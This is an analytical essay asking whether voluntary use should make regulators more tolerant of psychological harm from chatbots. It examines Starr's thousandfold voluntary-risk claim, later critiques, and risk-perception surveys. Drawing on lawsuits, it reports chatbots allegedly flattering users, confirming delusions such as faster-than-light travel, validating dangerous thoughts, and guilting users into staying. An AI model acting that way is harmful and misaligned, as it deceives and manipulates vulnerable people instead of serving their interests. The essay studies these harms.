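# Voluntary Use and the Regulation of Psychological Harm from Chatbots

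## The question and the terms it needs

A chatbot is a computer program that carries on a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in an enormous body of writing. About half of American adults now use a chatbot. Some users have suffered serious psychological harm during long conversations, and courts and legislatures are working out what the companies owe them. That question is complicated because these people chose to use a chatbot. Since the late 1960s, risk researchers have argued that people put up with much more danger from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards others impose on them, such as pollution. If that is right, and if using a chatbot is a choice in the same sense, the law might reasonably leave more of the risk with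 the user.

Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for help with coding and research. The rest of this account comes from his lawyers, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), so it gives only one side. He found ChatGPT useful enough to start paying for it in March 2024. Through the following winter he sent it ten to twenty messages a day, nearly all about work, with a few about a diet and his sister's baby shower. In April 2025 he started using it to try out ideas about physics. He sent more messages, wrote about his life and feelings, and began calling ChatGPT his "AI brother". It assured him that he had worked out how to travel faster than light. Over two days in late May he sent 1,460 messages. He had no previous psychiatric history, but between then and the end of August he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals.

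Reported psychological harm from chatbots can begin with ordinary use. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, recounts asking ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years, such as whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog, before a question about pi led him into a delusion. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes the lawsuit of Rita Chesterton, who used ChatGPT to build a database at work and alleges that she ended up talking to it day and night. OpenAI has disputed allegations of this kind and says it keeps improving ChatGPT's safeguards.

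Irwin signed up for ChatGPT, paid for it, and typed every message himself. If a factory near his house had leaked a solvent that caused the same psychosis, most people would probably hold the factory to a stricter standard, and one reason they would give is that Irwin never agreed to breathe the solvent. It is less clear how much he agreed to with ChatGPT. He signed up for a coding assistant, but his lawyers say that a year after he began paying, OpenAI expanded the model's memory of its users and released an update that the company conceded was "noticeably more sycophantic", meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. The company said it withdrew the update, but his lawyers say the withdrawal made no difference to him.

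### Chatbots, their users and the harms

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, handles a broad range of tasks, from drafting letters to writing code. A companion chatbot, such as those sold by Replika and Character.AI, serves an ongoing emotional or social relationship. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the Virginia legislature by its commission on technology and science, classifies products by what their makers design and market them for, but argues that the classification is of little use to lawmakers. Its evidence is mainly about which products people use for company. In one British survey of teenagers, ChatGPT was the favourite "companion". In another British study, only 5% of the people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot sold for companionship.

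Interviews also support this. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research at Data & Society, a research institute whose staff spoke with users, therapists and developers. People turned to general-purpose chatbots when they were alone and upset, and most knew they were not talking to a human.

The type of product still matters somewhat. JCOTS also cites a study of simulated or reported adolescent mental health emergencies, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion products 22% of the time.

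It makes sense, then, to count a chatbot as a companion if its maker designs it for a relationship or a particular person uses it for one. By that definition, Irwin's ChatGPT was a work tool in 2024 and a companion by May 2025, though the subscription was the same throughout.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, about half of those daily. One in ten adults, equivalent to more than 25 million people, used them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among those under 30. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

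*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots and 12% had gone to them for emotional support or advice. The second figure depends heavily on the question asked. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, but that group excludes non-users and includes younger children, and talking about a problem is broader than seeking support.

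The psychological harms at issue are these, most of them from the list in JCOTS:

- Delusion: the user takes the chatbot's inventions for fact and loses touch with shared reality.
- Emotional dependence: the user grows so attached that a change in the product brings grief or anxiety.
- Withdrawal: conversations with the chatbot crowd out friends and family, and social skills weaken.
- Worsened depression: low mood deepens over the period of use.
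- Self-harm, suicide or violence: the chatbot's replies validate a dangerous thought and the user acts on it.
- Trauma: abusive or unwanted sexual content leaves the user distressed.

JCOTS lists manipulation as a further harm, such as replies that make a user feel guilty about leaving. Manipulation is also relevant to whether the user is choosing freely. How common these harms are, and how far chatbots cause them, is a separate and unsettled question.

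### Risk, acceptance and duty

A voluntary risk is one that a person runs by choice. A risk is involuntary if somebody else imposes it, or if the person does not know of it or cannot reasonably avoid it. Most authors treat voluntariness as a matter of degree. For example, a man who drives to work because no bus runs has chosen the risk of a crash, but less freely than a man who races cars at weekends.

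Acceptable risk is the level of risk that people, or a regulator, will tolerate given the benefits and the cost of reducing it. Some regulators use the word more narrowly. In its online guidance, ONR, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, calls a risk "acceptable" only if people will take it more or less as it stands. It calls a risk "tolerable" if people will live with it for some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under review and reduces it where possible. The argument about chatbots requires only that the risk be tolerable in this sense, because nobody proposes that a regulator should ignore a case like Irwin's.

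A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. One of its two sources is negligence, the part of the law that deals with careless injury. In a negligence case, judges decide whether the defendant owed the injured person reasonable care. The injured person must also show that the defendant failed to provide it and that the failure caused the damage. Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes a current example. Hannah Madden, a 32-year-old who ended up in debt and in involuntary psychiatric care, accuses OpenAI of negligent design and negligent failure to warn her. She also brings strict liability claims, which do not require her to prove carelessness.

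A legislature can instead write the duty into a statute before anyone has sued. British safety law imposes a general duty on employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". HSE, the workplace safety regulator, uses a Court of Appeal case about an unsecured roadway in a coal mine to explain that the phrase means weighing a risk against the measures needed to remove it. HSE admits that the courts have given little further guidance, so even a written duty can leave much to judgment. American chatbot laws tend to name particular steps, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

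The legal effect of a user's choice to use a chatbot depends partly on the source of the company's duty. In a negligence case, the company may be able to argue that the user knew the danger and accepted it, a defence called assumption of risk. A statute can specify in advance whether the user's choice has any legal effect.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for leniency runs as follows:

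1. People accept much higher risks when they choose them than when others impose them.
2. Regulation should follow what people accept.
3. Chatbot use is voluntary.
4. So regulators should tolerate more psychological harm from chatbots than from imposed hazards.

Premise 1 is the factual claim that people tolerate much more risk from chosen activities than from unchosen ones when the benefits, the severity of the harm and their knowledge of it are about equal. If the gap closes once those factors are equal, the premise is false, because choice was only a proxy for something else. The most famous version of the claim, from the engineer Chauncey Starr in 1969, puts the difference at about a thousandfold. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, name two ways to find out what risks a society accepts. Researchers can ask people about their preferences in a survey, which gives expressed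 preferences, or infer revealed preferences from recorded statistics such as accident figures. Accident figures would be weak evidence for the premise if they reflected risks that people had failed to notice or could not change, since neither amounts to acceptance. The premise also needs a number for "much", because a factor of two would justify a very different policy from a factor of a thousand. To help here, it must hold for a small chance of losing one's grip on reality, which is a different kind of risk from a small chance of dying in a crash.

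Premise 2 says what regulators ought to do, so a survey alone could not establish it. One reason in its favour, found in the ONR guidance, is that experts alone should not judge whether a risk is tolerable, because other people have to bear it. The premise holds if people's acceptance reflects an informed view of their own interests and the risk falls mostly on them. It fails if they accept risks out of ignorance, habit or lack of alternatives, or if regulators have good reasons to protect them that do not depend on what they will accept. The coal-mine test, for instance, weighs the danger against the cost of removing it and takes no account of the miner's willingness to go underground.

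Someone who holds premise 2 must also say which evidence of acceptance counts. Millions of Americans use chatbots for emotional support. Yet *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of adults said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said they do more to help. A regulator who relies on behaviour could write the opposite rules from one who relies on opinion. Many of the adults surveyed do not use chatbots at all, so the two kinds of evidence come partly from different people.

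Whether chatbot use is voluntary (premise 3) depends first on what the user chooses. Opening an account is one choice, and sending the seven-hundredth message of the day is another. A person can also choose an activity without choosing a particular risk that comes with it, and the argument needs the risk to be voluntary because premise 1 is about voluntary risk. Premise 3 is true if users know roughly what may happen to them, have other places to turn, and can stop without much difficulty. It is less true if an employer or a lack of affordable care pushes them towards the chatbot, or if its design makes leaving hard. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults never use a chatbot, and that six in ten of those cite lack of interest as a major reason, so many people can evidently decline. But 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, and Irwin first came to ChatGPT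 that way. The answer may also differ for a child, or for an adult in the middle of a breakdown.

The conclusion in line 4 follows only if "voluntary" means the same thing throughout. If premise 1 is true of skiers who know that they may break a leg, then premise 3 has to mean that chatbot users choose in something like that way. The chosen and imposed hazards must also be alike in other respects, such as how bad the harm is, how useful the activity is and how cheaply the company could make it safer. A regulator might accept all three premises and still be strict with chatbots because a safeguard costs almost nothing. Harm to other people also complicates the argument. Irwin's lawyers say that during his illness he squeezed his mother tightly around the neck, and she had not chosen to use ChatGPT. Even if the conclusion holds, it would allow only more harm from chatbots than from, say, a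 factory's emissions. It would not settle how much more, or whether the company still owes its users a duty of care.

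## The claim that people accept a thousand times more risk by choice

The figure comes from *Social Benefit vs. Technological Risk*, a 1969 paper by Chauncey Starr in *Science*. Starr had worked on the Manhattan Project and on commercial nuclear power before he became dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. He wanted to know how much danger Americans would accept from a technology in return for its benefits. He compared the number of deaths from various activities with the monetary value of those activities, and he took the balance between the two as evidence of what risk Americans accepted.

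### How Starr arrived at it

Otway and Cohen grant in their critique that this revealed-preference method has one clear advantage over a questionnaire, which is that people made the decisions behind the statistics in real life, not in a laboratory. To draw conclusions from those decisions, Starr explicitly assumed that national accident records are "adequate for revealing consistent patterns of fatalities" in the public's use of technology, and that the preferences behind them are "sufficiently enduring to permit their use for predictive purposes".

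According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr also assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of any activity. Without that assumption, nobody could infer from the number of people who die in cars how many deaths Americans find acceptable.

Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. If a thousand people each ski for a hundred hours and one dies, the risk is one death per 100,000 hours. An hourly rate allows comparison between a sport people do on a few weekends and a hazard present all year. He measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For electricity, he estimated how much smaller the national economy would be without it. He then plotted each activity on a chart, with benefit on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis.

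He also sorted the activities by whether people chose the risk. He counted skiing as voluntary. The involuntary group consisted of motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Including motor vehicles and aviation seems odd, since people choose to buy cars and airline tickets. One possible defence is that passengers decide whether to fly, while the airline and its regulators decide how safe the aircraft is. But by that reasoning, chatbot use might also count as involuntary, because the user decides whether to open the chatbot and the company decides how it behaves.

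Otway and Cohen quote three results from the paper:

1. The public seems willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
2. The death rate from disease seems to act as a psychological yardstick for how much other risk people will accept.
3. Accepted risk seems to rise roughly with the third power of the benefit, real or imagined.

The third result is the cube law, R = kB³, where R is the accepted risk, B is the benefit and k is a constant. People accept eight times the risk if the benefit doubles, and a thousand times the risk if it rises tenfold. Starr based the law on mining accident rates, which rose with roughly the cube of the hourly wage, and on a similar pattern he saw among the activities on his chart.

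The thousandfold figure came from the same chart. Voluntary and involuntary activities lay along separate rising curves, and the voluntary curve was about a thousand times higher. The figure therefore compares activities of equal benefit. Slovic and colleagues illustrate it with skiing and food preservatives, although preservatives were not among Starr's four involuntary hazards. A single ratio also requires both curves to follow the cube law, or at least to have the same exponent. Otherwise, the ratio would change with the size of the benefit.

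Starr based the disease yardstick on trends over time. As more Americans began travelling by car, the risk of driving fell, then levelled off slightly below the risk of death from disease. Since nearly everybody travelled by car by then, he thought this level was probably "a true societal judgment" of how much risk was acceptable for the benefit.

Starr was more careful than many of the people who cited him. He wrote that "the indications are" that the ratio is about a thousand, and that risk is "crudely" proportional to the cube of benefit. In a letter from UCLA (1970) to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had discussed the paper in a newspaper column, he called the analysis approximate and exploratory, and denied any attempt to "establish or advocate social value criteria". He had wanted to describe the trade-off society makes in practice. He also wrote that a fuller study would have to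 count disabilities and other losses as well as deaths.

Otway and Cohen complain that others often cited the results without such qualifications and sometimes treated the equations as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) cite Starr to criticise AI companies that decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, because he held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. That view fits the letter to Lederberg, but it fits less well with premise 2 of the argument for leniency, which turns a description of what people have accepted into a rule for regulators.

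### Refitting the same data

Otway and Cohen kept Starr's data and changed as little as they could. They used a computer to find the power curves that best fitted the points on his chart.

Otway and Cohen began with the miners, whose wages pay for both their labour and the danger. They estimated the pay for labour alone at about $2.00 an hour in 1967 and subtracted it. The accident rate then rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay, rather than to its cube.

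Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour, and another pays $4.00 and has four times the accident rate. Total pay is 1.6 times as high in the second mine, and 1.6 cubed is about four, so the mines fit the cube law. Subtracting $2.00 an hour from each wage leaves extra pay of 50 cents in the first mine and $2.00 in the second. The second mine then has four times the extra pay and four times the accident rate, so accidents are proportional to extra pay rather than to its cube.

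The correction is rough. According to the guides to wage-setting that Otway and Cohen consulted, at most 10% of a wage is for danger, but by their subtraction, half of a $4.00 wage would be danger money. Otway and Cohen's other evidence against the mining result is stronger. Larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, yet the smaller mines had higher accident rates, so something besides danger was affecting pay. Connolly and Mazur added figures from other mining industries and states, and concluded that the data did not justify a cube law or any other general relationship.

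In the best-fitting curve for the voluntary activities on the chart, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit. The involuntary curve had only four points, and the one for natural hazards was unusable because Starr had assigned them no benefit, which made its position along the benefit axis arbitrary. In the best curve through the remaining three points, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit.

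| Data | Starr's exponent | Refitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mining accidents and wages | 3 | about 1, after subtracting basic pay |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | about 6, from three points |

Because the exponents differ, the two curves cross, and the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit. Otway and Cohen do not calculate how fast the ratio changes, but it can be calculated from the exponents. Each time the benefit doubles, accepted risk rises about 3.5 times on the voluntary curve and 64 times on the involuntary one. A thousandfold gap at one level of benefit would vanish by the time the benefit had grown about fivefold, and Starr's chart covers a much wider range. Past the crossing, the curves would imply that people accept more danger from imposed hazards than from chosen ones of equal benefit, which hardly anyone believes.

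So the new exponents are no better as laws than Starr's. Otway and Cohen acknowledge this. They fitted the curves only to test Starr's cubic relationships, and they warn that with so few points, moving one can change a curve drastically. The small number of points also makes the classification of driving important. If driving counts as voluntary, the involuntary group has only two usable points left, and a power curve can be fitted exactly to any two points.

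The electricity figure shows how far a point can move when the benefit is estimated differently. Starr reasoned that national income rises and falls with energy use, and that about 35% of the energy consumed in the United States went into producing electricity. He therefore credited electricity with about $1,000 per person per year, almost a quarter of national income per person. Otway and Cohen instead used the economic output of the country's electricity, gas and sanitary services, which was $25 billion, or only about $100 per person even if all of it were due to electricity. They do not call either figure correct. Starr's is closer to what the country would lose if the power went off, while theirs is closer to what the industry's output sells for.

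They don't take the example further, but the next step follows from the cube law. Suppose that Starr is right about everything else, and that the electricity point lies exactly a thousand times below the voluntary curve at a benefit of $1,000. The voluntary curve is a thousand times lower at $100 than at $1,000, because ten cubed is a thousand. So if the benefit is lowered to $100 and the death rate stays the same, the electricity point falls exactly on the curve. One defensible change in how the benefit is counted has removed the whole gap between chosen and imposed risk for the hazard most similar to a nuclear power station. The other involuntary points would stay where they were, so a curve through all of them would move by a different amount, but only two others have a measured benefit.

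Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control, and the possibility of avoiding a risk, play an important part in whether people accept it. They objected to putting a number on this effect from Starr's data, which they called speculative. Later survey studies, made partly in reply to Starr, found that familiarity, control and several other qualities of a hazard also matter. Starr's paper therefore gives premise 1 some support for the direction of the effect but very little for its size. A regulator would have no sound basis for multiplying a factory emissions limit by a thousand to get a limit for chatbots.

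### What people knew when they ran the risk

Even with better data, a researcher could not tell from an accident rate why people made the many decisions that produced it. Otway and Cohen note that people act on the risk they perceive, while the statistics record the actual risk. Someone who thinks an activity is harmless and someone who knows the odds and goes ahead anyway count equally in the figures.

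Van Horn and Wilson (1976), in *The Status of Risk-Benefit Analysis*, suggest that some people who live on flood plains misjudge the danger of floods, and that others stay because of jobs or family ties. A record of flood deaths would include both groups. Those who misjudge the danger have not meaningfully agreed to it. Those who stay for a job may understand the danger well, but they have accepted the job and the danger together, and might gladly take the same job on higher ground.

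Protective measures can make the misjudgment worse. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* describes how dams gave residents a false sense of security and encouraged too much building on the land below. Hurricane Agnes caused more than $3 billion of flood damage in Pennsylvania in 1972, although 66 dams protected the area. Victims of such floods typically rebuilt on the same site. Starr's method would count this rebuilding as evidence that Americans found the risk worth taking, but it might equally be evidence that they trusted the dams. A chatbot user who trusts the company's safeguards could be in a similar position, since his continued use doesn't show how much danger he thinks is left.

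Starr's trend for cars has a similar weakness. He did not claim that falling risk had caused people to take up driving, but Otway and Cohen worried that his charts would give readers that impression. They pointed out that while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation. People may have driven more because they could afford cars. If so, the level at which the death rate settled may have had little to do with judgments about safety, and its match with the death rate from disease may be a coincidence.

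*Social Benefit vs. Technological Risk* also prompted a brief commentary in outline form, *Note on Starr's analysis*. It starts from the idea that an activity must be worth its price plus whatever weight the person gives the danger. A skier who spends $500 a season and also risks injury must value skiing at more than $500. But this does not tie the danger to the price. According to the *Note*, Starr seems to treat the two as proportional, which has "no evident logical basis". The *Note* then lists questions such an analysis would still have to settle, including whether people had the information to perceive the risk and how to treat thrills. The danger itself may be part of what a skier pays for, in which case he is not weighing risk and benefit as separate quantities.

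This is probably less of a problem for chatbots, since the risk of losing touch with reality was not part of what Irwin was paying for. But it does make skiing a poor model for his case. Skiers can see the risk they take and may enjoy it, so their willingness to take it is weak evidence of how much hidden risk someone will accept from a coding assistant.

Starr's assumption that preferences endure is also harder to defend for a new product. Otway and Cohen doubted it even for established technologies, because technology changes society quickly and people who later have better or worse information may decide differently. Van Horn and Wilson likewise warn that comparing a predicted future risk with the statistics of past ones can mislead, especially if the prediction comes without its uncertainties. Starr had figures on cars for much of the twentieth century, whereas a chatbot can change within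 a single subscription. If ChatGPT changed as Irwin's lawyers say it did, his decision to start paying in March 2024 is poor evidence of what he would have accepted from the version he was using a year later.

### From deaths to delusion and dependence

Starr's chart covers only risks of accidental death. The chatbot harms at issue include suicide, but most, such as delusion, withdrawal and emotional dependence, are not fatal. Starr's letter from UCLA shows that he regarded counting only deaths as a first step. Including other harms is difficult because disabilities are harder to add up than deaths.

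An analyst putting Irwin's case on the chart would first have to decide how much it weighs against a death. The analyst could use his 63 days in psychiatric hospitals as a measure, but would then have to decide how to add up days. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr described one system of values that "charges an increasing social cost to each successive disability day". Under that system, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, and Irwin's 63 days count for more than one day lost by each of 63 users. Under a system that totals the days, the two are equal. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that democratic governments use a mixture of approaches. An accident record cannot settle which mixture is right, and the electricity example is a reason not to assume that the choice makes little difference to the answer.

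Deaths per hour of exposure also works best as a measure when each hour carries a similar risk. Irwin went from a modest number of messages a day, nearly all about work, to hundreds a day. An average over the whole period would overstate the risk of his early use and greatly understate the risk of his late use. The *Note on Starr's analysis* asks what the "proper bounds for a defined activity" are when its risks vary widely, with driving and guns as examples. For chatbots, someone would have to decide whether a question about shepherd's pie and an all-night conversation about faster-than-light travel belong to the same activity.

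Dependence can also lower the measured risk per hour, because it increases the hours of use that the analyst divides by. Suppose a hundred people use a chatbot for ten hours each and one becomes dependent on it. The rate is one case per thousand hours. If the dependent user then spends another thousand hours with the chatbot, the rate drops to one case per two thousand hours, although nobody is any safer. A fatal skiing accident does not have this effect, because the victim adds no more hours of skiing.

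The measure of benefit could be wrong in the same direction. If an analyst measured a chatbot's benefit by what its users pay, a user who grew so attached that he doubled his spending would appear to benefit twice as much. The cube law would then imply that he accepts eight times the risk, even though part of the extra spending is a symptom of the harm.

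## What surveys find people weigh besides choice

Accident records show which risks people took, but not what they knew or would have preferred. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people directly, surveying 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, smoking, pesticides and nuclear power. Hundreds of later studies have drawn on the study's ideas. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013 with the same 30 items and almost the same instructions, so answers given 35 years apart can be compared (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

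### How the survey works

The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Some participants judged how much each item benefits society, and the others judged the risk of dying from it. They put the 30 items in order, gave the lowest a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that an item with twice the risk got 20.
2. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change.
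3. Everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics.

In the second part, the researchers told participants that a risk was acceptable if more safety would not be worth restricting or changing the activity, and that an unacceptable risk should lead to "serious action, such as legislation." They then calculated the acceptable risk by dividing the perceived risk by the factor participants gave. If participants scored an activity's risk at 60 and wanted it three times safer, its acceptable risk was 20.

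Unlike Starr's method, this one does not assume that society has already found the right balance between risk and benefit. The share of judgments that an item should be safer fell from half in 1978 to 26% in 2013, while the share that its risk was acceptable rose from 40% to 66%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the risks had actually fallen, though the two surveys also had different respondents.

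The nine characteristics were whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well scientists know it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people dread it at a gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Participants rated voluntariness from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary) and were told to answer near the middle if people choose some of an activity's risks but not others. In 2013, skiing averaged 1.6 and nuclear power 5.1. Motor vehicles averaged 3.0 and commercial aviation 2.9, both on the voluntary side of the midpoint, although Starr had classed them as involuntary. Smoking averaged 1.7, almost the same as skiing, even though nicotine is addictive. Participants may have been thinking of the decision to start smoking. If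 so, they might also rate chatbot use as voluntary without considering how hard some users find it to stop.

### Choice and perceived risk

In the 1978 answers, voluntariness had almost nothing to do with how risky people thought an activity was. The correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Newness and control also had correlations close to zero. Dread had a correlation of 0.64 with perceived risk, and the likelihood of death correlated about as strongly.

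*Rating the Risks* compares the League's answers with those of students, members of a group called the Active Club, and experts on risk. The League members' and students' judgments could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to kill, together with their estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Their ratings of how voluntary each risk was could therefore have added very little to the prediction. The experts' judgments closely followed the number of deaths per year and had no relationship to any of the nine characteristics.

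These results do not refute the claim that people accept more risk when they choose it, because perceiving a risk differs from accepting it. Someone might think that skiing and a chemical plant are equally dangerous and still accept more danger from skiing. The second part of the questionnaire is more relevant because it covered acceptable risk, which rose somewhat with perceived benefit in 1978. The correlations were 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. This agrees with the direction of Starr's result, but not with a relationship as exact as a cube law. Slovic and colleagues concluded from this and later surveys that choice, the influence Starr had identified, was one of several. Others include familiarity, control, knowledge, the potential for catastrophe, and how fairly a technology spreads its risks and benefits.

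The 2013 results on acceptable risk are hard to trust because some figures in the published table may be in the wrong rows. According to the table, participants wanted skiing to be about twelve times safer but wanted handguns left almost as they were, although they had rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between acceptable risk and benefit, but if the rows are wrong, that finding may be wrong too. The ratings of perceived risk and of the nine characteristics do not have this problem.

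### Why the effect of choice is hard to isolate

Activities that people regard as voluntary tend to have other reassuring qualities. In a 2013 survey, participants tended to rate the more voluntary items as more controllable (a correlation of 0.80), older and more familiar (0.71), and better known to the people exposed (0.64). A skier chooses to ski, can slow down, and knows about broken legs, while someone living near a nuclear power station may have none of these advantages. If people tolerate more danger from skiing, they might be responding to any or all of these differences.

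Fox-Glassman and Weber tried to separate the effects of the characteristics with a regression, which estimates how perceived risk changes with one characteristic while the other eight stay the same. Each one-point step towards "involuntary" added 10.2 points of perceived risk, on a scale where average scores ran from 17 to 77. This appears at first to isolate the effect of choice, which was not possible with Starr's data.

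But in the same model, each one-point step towards "controllable" added 14.7 points of perceived risk, so people, strangely, seemed to see more danger in hazards they could do more about. Since involuntary hazards are usually hard to control, the two effects offset each other. By the study's figures, an item one point more involuntary than another was typically about 0.7 points less controllable. The lower controllability removes roughly 10.6 points of perceived risk, slightly more than the 10.2 that involuntariness adds. With the other seven characteristics included, the overall difference is still about zero, much as in 1978.

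So the model's estimate of the effect of choice depends entirely on comparing hazards that differ in choice but are otherwise alike, and the list contains few such pairs. With nine overlapping characteristics and only 30 items, a few unusual items could easily produce the result. Handguns, for instance, scored high for both risk and control.

Benefit causes a similar difficulty. In the 2013 model, each step towards "involuntary" went with 15.6 more points of perceived benefit. Electric power and vaccinations had the highest and third-highest benefit scores, and both were among the less voluntary items. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that society is more willing to impose a risky technology on people if it does a lot of good. The claim about voluntary risk concerns activities of equal benefit, so comparing chosen and imposed hazards without accounting for benefit does not test it.

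### The two dimensions, dread and unknown risk

The nine ratings overlap so much that researchers usually condense them by factor analysis. If the tall people in a group also have long arms and large feet, a single score for body size can stand in for all three measurements. Similarly, people tended to rate new hazards as slow to cause harm and poorly known, so one score can represent all three ratings.

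A computer first finds the weighted combination of the nine ratings that accounts for the most variation between hazards. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. The two resulting scores together accounted for about 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013. A characteristic's correlation with a score is called its loading, and researchers name each score after the characteristics with the strongest loadings.

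The two scores became known as unknown risk and dread risk. In 2013 a hazard scored high on unknown risk if people thought it was new, delayed in its effects, and poorly understood by science and by those exposed. It scored high on dread risk if people felt a gut fear of it and thought it was uncontrollable, likely to be fatal, and able to kill many at once. Slovic and colleagues report that dread risk predicts what the public wants from government better than unknown risk does. The higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Several studies also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

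Voluntariness does not have a dimension of its own. In 1978, involuntariness had a loading of 0.89 on unknown risk and 0.03 on dread risk. In 2013 the loadings were 0.64 and 0.65, so it was as much a part of dread risk as of unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe this as one of the notable differences between the studies. The change does not necessarily mean that Americans had come to dread imposed risks much more than they did in the 1970s.

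The figures do not support that conclusion, because the dimensions changed between the two studies. In 1978 the gut-dread rating loaded 0.67 on the unknown-risk score and 0.60 on the other, so it belonged to both. Multiplying two characteristics' loadings on each score and adding the products gives roughly the correlation between them. For involuntariness and gut dread in 1978, that is 0.89 × 0.67 plus 0.03 × 0.60, or about 0.61. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured a correlation of only 0.39 in 2013. People's dread of a hazard therefore seems to have been, if anything, more closely connected with involuntariness in 1978 than in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber also note that Slovic and his colleagues had already found "involuntary" within the dread dimension by 1985.

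People ranked the 30 items in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978, with correlations of 0.91 for benefit and 0.83 for risk. But nuclear power, an extreme case on both dimensions in 1978, ranked only tenth for unknown risk in 2013. Vaccinations rose on both dimensions, even though they had become safer. A new technology may therefore come to seem less mysterious with time, but a regulator could not count on it.

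### Who answered

Neither group of participants was a good sample of the American public. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues described the League as generally liberal and environmentally minded. The choice of participants might matter a lot, since in *Rating the Risks* the League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the Active Club members ranked it eighth.

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and dropped eight who were not reading the instructions. The remaining 75 were more varied than the League members, but 52% were Democrats, compared with 31% of Americans at the time. They received $3 for a survey that took about an hour and a half, which may not have encouraged them to think carefully about 30 items on nine scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber say neither sample was large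 enough to compare the two years precisely.

Both studies also relied on averages, which can hide disagreement. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Tiemann and Tiemann that grouped people by how they thought about risk and benefit. One group saw some activities as both dangerous and very useful, while another saw useful activities as safe and dangerous ones as useless. If people are similarly divided over chatbots, with enthusiasts who see little danger and sceptics who see little benefit, the average answer might reflect the views of very few people.

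### Where chatbots would fall

No survey of this kind seems to have included chatbots, so any placement of them is a guess. The table below gives average ratings from 2013 for three items, alongside a likely answer for the psychological harms of chatbots.

| Characteristic (1 to 7) | Skiing | Contraceptives | Nuclear power | Chatbots (a guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.1 | fairly voluntary |
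| Immediate to delayed | 2.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 | delayed |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 1.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | poorly known |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | poorly known |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 5.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 | unclear |
| New to old | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 | new |
| Kills one at a time to many at once | 2.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | one at a time |
| Common to dreaded | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.3 | unclear |
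| Not fatal to fatal | 3.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 | mostly not fatal |

People choose to use chatbots, as they choose to ski, but chatbots are new, and their harms are poorly known and can take months to appear. The voluntary activities in the surveys were usually familiar and well understood. If people are lenient towards those activities partly because they understand them, they may not be as lenient towards chatbots. It is also hard to judge how much control chatbot users have. The questionnaire asked whether skill or care could prevent harm, and a user who is losing touch with reality may no longer be able to exercise either.

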